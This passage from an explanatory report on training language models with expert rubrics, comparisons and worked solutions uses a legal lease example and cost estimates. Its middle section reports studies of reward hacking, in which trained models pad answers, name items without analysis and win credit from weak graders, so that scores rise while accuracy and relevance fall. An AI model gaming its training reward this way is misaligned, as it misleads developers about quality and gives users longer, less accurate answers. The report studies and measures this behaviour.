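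German courts also forbid examiners to penalise the same mistake twice when a later step is wrong only because of an earlier one. An issue tree with a reward for the final order routinely penalises such mistakes twice. In Orrin's case, the mistake about notice led to a loss of 0.75 points on that issue and another five on the order.

### Whether lawyers would see an improvement

One Korean study and one Chinese study offer some evidence that rewarding legal reasoning works better than rewarding only the result. There is also evidence that a task-specific rubric usually helps a model mark more like a human examiner. But no published study seems to have trained a model on rubrics that lawyers wrote and then asked lawyers to judge its work, so the claim that such training leads to work lawyers consider better is plausible but untested.

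The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could train one model on the PRBench criteria and another on a simple rating of each answer, then have practising lawyers compare the two models' answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote which. Goel and colleagues had experts compare research plans in much the same way. The answers should be of similar length, because the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to favour longer drafts. The lawyers should also record whether either answer was good enough to send to a client.

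## When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

Most of the gains researchers have reported in medicine, science and law are in rubric scores. A higher score is good only if the answers improved too. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the score used in training without making the improvement that the score was meant to measure.

Sometimes the grader is at fault. A draft might tell the founder only that "the lease contains notice provisions", and the grader might still credit it with stating the sixty-day deadline. In other cases the rubric is at fault. A draft could meet every criterion in the lease rubric and also include three pages on the history of commercial leases. Even a perfect grader would give it full marks, because no criterion mentions padding.

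### Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how often graders make this mistake as training goes on. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three more advanced models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

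Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader, weighted by points, every panel member rejected. If the grader newly credits a draft with quoting Varley's consent requirement (3 points) and stating the deadline (2 points), but no panel member can find the deadline, the share is 2 of the 5 points, or 40 per cent.

Some of the model's apparent progress between one check and the next was credit that the panel refused. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not climb. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the small model did.

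The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers, its members scored about 80 for agreement with medical and science experts, where 100 is perfect. The strong grader also scored about 80 and the weak one about 75, so a small difference in accuracy was enough to produce very different training results.

The grader's errors were of three kinds, in similar proportions:

- **Part of a criterion counted as the whole (36 per cent).** The rubric asks for written consent, and the draft mentions only consent.
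- **The grader filled in what the answer left unsaid (35 per cent).** The draft says that time is short, and the grader infers the sixty-day deadline.
- **Something related counted as the thing itself (29 per cent).** The draft advises notifying Varley, and the grader treats this as asking for consent.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a rubric criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the edited answers credit for that criterion 82.0 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8 per cent of the time.

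In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Vague wording is part of the problem. The criterion "asks for the patient's location" is harder to misread than "considers the patient's location".

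A single wrongly awarded credit can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four drafts about the lease deserve scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.55. If the grader credits the third draft with a quotation it doesn't contain, its score rises to 0.8. Training then reinforces that draft more than any of the others, when the correct score would have made it less likely.

Fan and Yoon's remedy has the grader score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three scores. Their full system also rewords unclear criteria and adjusts weights during training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Removing the evidence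 checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But a different version of the training algorithm reached 13.3 without any of these changes, and each figure comes from one training run, so the checks are promising but unproven.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

After training with the strong grader in medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Judging without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

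| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could ramble or mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics.

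When the panel judged without the rubric, it still had instructions to consider five qualities, including conciseness, and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. These instructions may have widened the gap. On HealthBench questions, the panel rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall.

### Buying back a missed decision

Adding up points can do harm even when every criterion is sensible. Suppose a lawyer writes a longer rubric for the lease question, and two new drafts meet these criteria:

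| Criterion | Points | Draft F | Draft G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the founder not to complete until Varley consents | 4 | Yes | No |
| Says that the consent must be in writing | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests warning the fund about a delay | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what a change of control is | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that a landlord can end a lease for a breach | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends keeping copies of letters | 1 | No | Yes |
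| **Total** | **12** | **7** | **8** |

Draft G wins even though it doesn't tell the founder to wait. It loses four points for that omission but gains five for background that any model could supply.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria that belong together and paying for a group only if all of them hold:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

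Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the first three lease criteria form one group and the last three form another, draft F keeps its 7 points and draft G falls to 5. The rule can also be harsh, since draft F would score zero if it didn't mention the fund.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum and graded it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for each conversation (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria (appropriateness), such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in a long answer.

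The incentive was visible before any training. Researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, since no criterion forbade such tests. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

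They then varied the reward and trained again:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria counting triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
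| Whole list read at once, one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria helped, as did giving the whole list a single score, which had also helped in Gunjal and colleagues' study. Shorter answers and heavier weights on the critical criteria did not help. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to missing criteria, while this study attributes it to adding up criterion scores, and the table supports both explanations. Rewritten groups raised appropriateness by 10.8 points, the criterion on scope raised it by 8.2, and the two together raised it by 17.1. Even so, no rubric reward brought the model back to where it had started.

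Fine-tuning on example answers scored higher on both measures, with 35.1 for coverage and 66.3 for appropriateness. Language models had written those examples, and the dataset's builders had picked the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model also lost about five points on a test of graduate-level science.

Appropriateness, judged on four general criteria such as including only material that helps, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Rubrics in every field rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. Medical rubrics also gave a lot of credit for merely naming things, which gave a model a second easy way to score. Naming earned no credit in science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy.

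Nobody has explained why writing improved. The researchers suggest that trained models may work extra material into a piece instead of adding it at the end, but position made little difference in a follow-up test. Writing also had the lowest score before training, so it had the most room to improve.

### Errors among the best answers

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, so a grader's mistakes about excellent answers should matter more than its mistakes about poor ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this exact. In their model, an answer's true quality is the share of the original model's answers that it beats. To find the average quality after ideal training, they weight the original model's answers by their scores, $u$, which run from 0 to 1:

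$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the score, so high-scoring answers count for most. Suppose a grader ranks everything correctly except the best tenth of answers, which it ranks in reverse:

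| $\beta$ | Average quality, correct ranking | Average quality, best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 91.0% |

With the faulty grader, quality improves at first and then declines as the penalty weakens and the model is optimized more strongly for the score. Reversing the worst tenth instead would change almost nothing, because the trained model hardly ever writes such answers.

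The lease rubric had this weakness, since it scored draft C no higher than draft A. But the theorem doesn't cover padding, because it assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, and long and short versions of the same advice often get different scores.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that rubrics should come from comparisons between excellent answers. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric, compare two strong models' answers and add criteria for the differences. The resulting medical model scored 0.300 on HealthBench with the first rubric, 0.291 after one comparison of merely good answers, and 0.351 after four comparisons of varied, excellent ones. A developer could give the same comparisons to doctors, who may notice differences that GPT-4.1 misses.

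### Leaving out criteria at random

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a model can find one trick that satisfies a criterion and use it in every answer. For example, opening with a neat summary may always earn the points for being well organised. As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

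The researchers trained models on GPT-4o-mini's grades and, every 20 steps, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, grade them too. Without dropout, which ignores half the grading criteria during training, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Late in training, dropout raised the average score from Claude to 30.1 in medicine, compared with 28.2 without it, and to 57.4 in science, compared with 50.4.

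Dropout barely changed the best medical score reached during training (31.5 against 31.2). It mostly slows the later decline, so a developer who stopped at the peak would do about as well without it. Finding the peak normally takes an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They measured how likely the model would be, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it writes when it can see the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

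Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts varied most between answers, as some methods used in medicine do. This did worse than keeping the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2), perhaps because it concentrates training on the criteria the model is already exploiting. They tested one such method, with one run per setting.

Dropout works less well when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each one independently half the time removes the requirement only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together fixed this and improved results further, but dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

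### Relevance, proportion and restraint

The qualities that suffered in these studies are hard to list in advance because they depend on the rest of the answer and on who is asking. A sentence about a landlord's right to end a lease may be useful in a long memo but needlessly alarming in a short email to the founder. Experts know what to leave out, and a list of what to include doesn't capture that judgment.

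Experts can write down some of what an answer should avoid, as the physicians did when they warned against burying a referral. Such criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight in HealthBench, compared with less than 9 per cent in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used for training. But graders apply them unreliably. The training grader failed 54 per cent of the original model's answers for going out of scope, and a stronger model that checked a sample of those verdicts found about half unjustified.

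A comparison can record an expert's preference for restraint without anyone defining restraint, as when the lawyer chose the shorter of two correct drafts about Brackley. But the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer drafts, so comparisons could also teach a model to pad its answers.

In all five of these studies, models judged the quality of the answers. No doctors or scientists assessed whether the trained models' answers had got worse, and the judging models sometimes reached opposite verdicts. When they compared pairs of science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90 per cent of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1 per cent. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but appropriateness fell by 28 points on its grades and by only 8 on those of a model related to the training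 grader. The best human evidence points the other way, since experts in Goel and colleagues' study usually preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans, though that training had a strict length limit.

Replacing the rubric with a reward model fitted to experts' choices would not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true quality rose and then fell during training against a learned reward model. With either kind of reward, a developer needs experts to read some answers during training and judge whether quality is still improving.

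## What an hour of expert time yields in each format

Experts can read only a few of a model's answers during training, and their time is expensive. A developer who has ten hours of a lawyer's time must decide whether to use them for worked solutions, rubrics or comparisons. One way to decide is to estimate how much an hour of each would reduce the developer's uncertainty about what the lawyer considers good.

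### Counting in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely, and each doubling of the number of equally likely possibilities adds another bit. If the lawyer is equally likely to hold any of eight standards, the uncertainty is three bits. Evidence that rules out all but two leaves one bit of uncertainty, so it provides two bits of information.

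A comparison has two possible results, so it can carry at most one bit. A worked solution, such as a letter written by a lawyer, can carry far more because the lawyer chooses from an enormous number of possible letters. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that, when people teach robots, a demonstration shows what a person does at every moment, while a comparison shows only which of two whole performances the person prefers.

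Much of the information in a letter has nothing to do with legal judgment. If a model gave each word of an 80-word letter a probability of one in four, the letter would carry 160 bits, but some of those bits would only reflect the lawyer's choice of "waiver" over "consent".

Most comparisons carry much less than one bit. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, calculate the expected information as

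$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer, $\omega$ is the person's standard, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the standard, because the person may hesitate or make mistakes.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. The car can't predict the answer, but the owner can't tell the speeds apart, so the reply gives the car almost no information. An earlier method chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, showing a person the same option twice is as good as any question.

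### One model for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person often makes without thinking of it as a choice. Someone who pushes a robot away or switches it off has chosen that over letting it continue. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, use this framework, which in simplified form is

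$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $r(c)$ is how much the person values option $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they value most. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta$ added. For a worked solution, the options are all the answers the expert could have written. The framework also covers scoring rules that a person writes to stand in for what they want, such as a rubric.

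An invented example shows how the size of the set matters. Suppose the lawyer could write any of 100 letters about Varley's lease. The developer thinks four of them are equally likely to be the lawyer's favourite and rules out the rest, so the uncertainty is two bits. The lawyer values the favourite at 1 and every other letter at 0. The developer can ask the lawyer either to write a worked solution or to choose between two of the four letters.

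| | Reliable lawyer ($\beta = 8$) | Unreliable lawyer ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the favourite letter | 97% of the time | 7% of the time |
| Picks the favourite if it is one of the two drafts | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| Information in a worked solution | 1.93 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Information in a comparison | 0.50 bits | 0.24 bits |

The worked solution is much better if the lawyer is reliable. The comparison is better if the lawyer is unreliable, because an unreliable lawyer usually writes one of the 96 letters that don't help identify which of the four is the favourite, and the comparison leaves those letters out. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated navigation tasks. They used the same $\beta$ for both kinds of feedback, but choosing is often easier than doing, which would favour comparisons further.

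They also found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it, because the program then treats the person's mistakes as preferences. They estimated it by first asking people for feedback toward goals the researchers already knew. A developer could estimate it for lawyers by including some pairs of drafts in which one has a planted error, and counting how often each lawyer picks the sound draft.

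### Demonstrations and comparisons together

The best measurements of how the two formats combine come from robotics. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had a program learn a simulated person's goals from comparisons, with or without a demonstration first. One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught it as much as a larger number of comparisons alone:

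| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

A demonstration was therefore worth between 10 and 25 comparisons. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved learning in the landing task, but in the driving task it helped only for the first few comparisons. With the robot arm, learning was worse with three demonstrations than with one, though still better than with none. Palan and colleagues say that good demonstrations are harder to give with the arm, and that several poor ones make the program confident about the wrong goals. Paying lawyers to write more solutions outside their specialty could have a similar effect.

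Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more of them preferred the mixed method and thought its robot did the task better. Many struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some robots trained only on demonstrations learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal. But people did not find the mixed method easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

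Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first is at least as good as collecting them last, if the program chooses its questions to gain the most information. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but the program can use an early one to ask better questions. Ghosal and colleagues warn against always doing this, since an unreliable person's demonstrations may not be worth collecting.

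These robots had only a few goals to learn, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the researchers had listed them in advance. Nobody has such a list for legal advice, so the number of comparisons that teach as much as one demonstration could be very different there.

A demonstration may also show what people do rather than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Similarly, a lawyer who writes long letters might prefer to send a short one that someone else drafted.

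A comparison can carry more information if it has more options. Choosing the best of three drafts gives up to 1.6 bits, and ranking all three gives up to 2.6. Palan and colleagues found that in two of the simulated tasks, the program learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

### The lawyers' minutes

JudgmentBench is one of the few sources that allow a rough estimate for professional work. Yang and colleagues report that a comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and scoring one draft against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes. The lawyers in the study ranked the higher-level draft first 66.9 per cent of the time when comparing drafts and 54.2 per cent of the time when scoring them.

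The following calculation is not theirs. It treats each result as a noisy answer to the question of which draft was meant to be better. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and a judgment is right with probability $p$, it carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A judgment that is always right carries one bit, and a coin toss carries none.

| | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
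| Chance of being right | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Bits per judgment | 0.084 | 0.005 |
| Judgments per hour | 31 | 13 |
| Bits per hour | 2.6 | 0.07 |

Comparing comes out about 40 times better per hour, mostly because of accuracy. It was only about two and a half times as fast.

The ratio is too rough to use for planning. Part of the lawyers' accuracy came from the better drafts being longer, and the study's estimate for drafts of equal length was about 57 per cent. At that accuracy, an hour of comparisons yields about 0.4 bits, a sixth of the figure in the table. Nobody made the same estimate for rubric scores, which may also have depended on length. Yang and colleagues add that comparing may have been quick partly because lawyers took shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft.

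The estimate treats every pair of drafts as independent evidence, although each lawyer judged three drafts per task. If a lawyer scores the excellent draft above the good one and the good one above the intermediate one, the excellent draft must also score above the intermediate one. Comparisons have much the same problem, because a consistent lawyer's first two choices often determine the third. Both hourly figures are therefore probably too high.

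Ties make the rubric look worse than it was, because the win rate counts a tie as half right, while a developer can see which pairs tied and ignore them. If half the pairs had tied, the rubric would have ranked the other half correctly 58 per cent of the time, and its scores would carry about 0.01 bits of information per pair, twice the figure above.

The estimate's largest omission is everything a rubric records besides the order of the drafts. A lawyer who scores a draft on 15 criteria gives 15 verdicts, which show what was wrong with it. The estimate also measures agreement with the levels in the researchers' prompt, so a senior lawyer's reasonable objection to that prompt would count as noise.

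Judgments that yield more bits an hour are not always more useful. The professionals who compared work for OpenAI's GDPval took more than an hour over each pair. If they picked the stronger piece 82 per cent of the time, which would explain how often they agreed, each comparison carried about a third of a bit. That is far less per hour than the lawyers' 2.6 bits, but a developer might reasonably trust the slower verdicts more, because the number of bits doesn't show whether a judge noticed a serious error or only a neater layout.

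### Writing a rubric once and using it many times

The lawyers in JudgmentBench applied rubrics that other experts had already written, so 4.73 minutes leaves out the cost of writing them. A developer pays for the writing once and can then use the rubric on many answers. The expert time per answer is

$$c = \frac{F}{n} + a$$

where $F$ is the time to write the rubric, $n$ is the number of answers it grades, and $a$ is the expert time to apply it to one answer. If a language model does the grading, $a$ falls to nearly zero, apart from any time that experts spend checking the grades.

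Suppose a rubric takes ten hours to write, a little less than the legal-summary rubric described earlier. If training uses the rubric's question 20 times and the policy writes eight answers each time, the rubric grades 160 answers.

| Answers graded | Minutes per answer, lawyer grading | Minutes per answer, model grading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| 160 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,600 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

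Comparisons need no such setup time. If each draft appears in 14 comparisons, and each comparison covers two drafts, a lawyer spends about 13.4 minutes per draft at JudgmentBench's speed. The ten-hour rubric starts to save lawyer time after about 45 drafts if a model applies it, and after about 69 if a lawyer does. For a one-time ranking of 20 drafts, comparisons take less time.

Comparisons can also be reused in training, because a reward model fitted to them can score any number of answers. Ten hours of expert time would produce about 310 comparisons spread over many questions, or one rubric that grades answers to a single question. The comparisons have the advantage if one standard applies across many questions. The rubric is the better use of the time if the question matters a great deal and depends on details that a general reward model would miss.

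The answer count in the formula should include only answers the rubric can tell apart. Tkachenko and colleagues say that a rubric needs headroom, meaning it can still detect flaws in the answers of stronger future models. If every answer after the tenth of the 20 rounds met every criterion, only 80 answers would be useful for training, and the expert time per useful answer would double to 7.5 minutes. Having a language model draft the rubric would reduce $F$, but somebody still has to check the draft, and each extra criterion adds review time.

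### What the time costs

Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those at partner firms and $125 an hour for those recruited through Snorkel AI. At those rates, the 242 hours of judging were worth about $48,500, an average of $200 an hour. The rates don't show what the lawyers were paid, and many worked for free, but they give a range for an estimate.

| Task | Time | At $125 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
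|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1.92 minutes | $4 | $32 |
| Scoring one draft | 4.73 minutes | $10 | $79 |
| Writing one ten-hour rubric | 600 minutes | $1,250 | $10,000 |

A lawyer's hourly rate affects cost more than the choice between comparing and scoring. At JudgmentBench's speeds, a comparison by a partner-firm lawyer costs three times as much as a rubric scoring by a lawyer at the lower rate. The most experienced lawyers in that study were no better at finding the intended order, so a developer should test whether the higher rate gets better judgments before paying it.

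Worked solutions to very hard problems can cost far more. Mendes and colleagues write that an expert solution "could cost upwards of $1,000", citing Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. That article reports a different kind of figure, a $7,500 prize that mathematicians earned for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. The prize covered inventing the problem as well as being able to solve it.

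At a meeting in Berkeley in spring 2025, thirty leading mathematicians worked for two days and found ten questions that o4-mini could not answer, which works out to six days of one mathematician's time per question.

### When the model is already good

The value of a worked solution depends on what the model can already do. If the model gave each word of the 80-word letter a probability of 0.9, the letter would carry about 12 bits instead of 160, and training on it would change the model very little.

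A surprising solution is useful only if it is better than what the model would have written. If the lawyer's letter is worse, the imitation loss pushes the model toward a worse answer, and pushes harder the more the two differ. The evidence from Mendes and colleagues that expert solutions help comes from small models, so it doesn't show whether they help models that write better solutions than the expert does.

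Worked solutions can also help on fewer problems as models improve, and this can happen quickly. The Berkeley questions were meant for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Scientific American, the best earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's questions, but by April 2025 o4-mini could solve about 20 per cent of those in the easier tiers.

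A developer can check whether solutions are still worth buying by asking other experts to compare them with the model's drafts, without telling them which is which. If the experts usually prefer the model's drafts, the developer should stop buying solutions for that kind of task and could spend the money on comparisons or critiques instead, since an expert may spot a fault in an answer that is better than their own.

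Comparisons also yield less as models improve, because the drafts become harder to tell apart. While designing JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tried several ways of making better and worse drafts. GPT-5.4 picked the intended draft up to 90 per cent of the time with some of these methods, but about 69 per cent of the time with the drafts they used. By the formula above, those rates give 0.53 and 0.11 bits per judgment. A developer loses less than this difference suggests, because the results of easy comparisons are often predictable and the developer learns little from them.

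Bıyık and colleagues propose that the program stop asking questions when no remaining question would yield enough information to justify the effort it takes, such as the minutes spent answering. To apply this rule, a developer has to decide how many minutes of a lawyer's time one bit of information is worth. The formula doesn't supply that number, which depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the founder.
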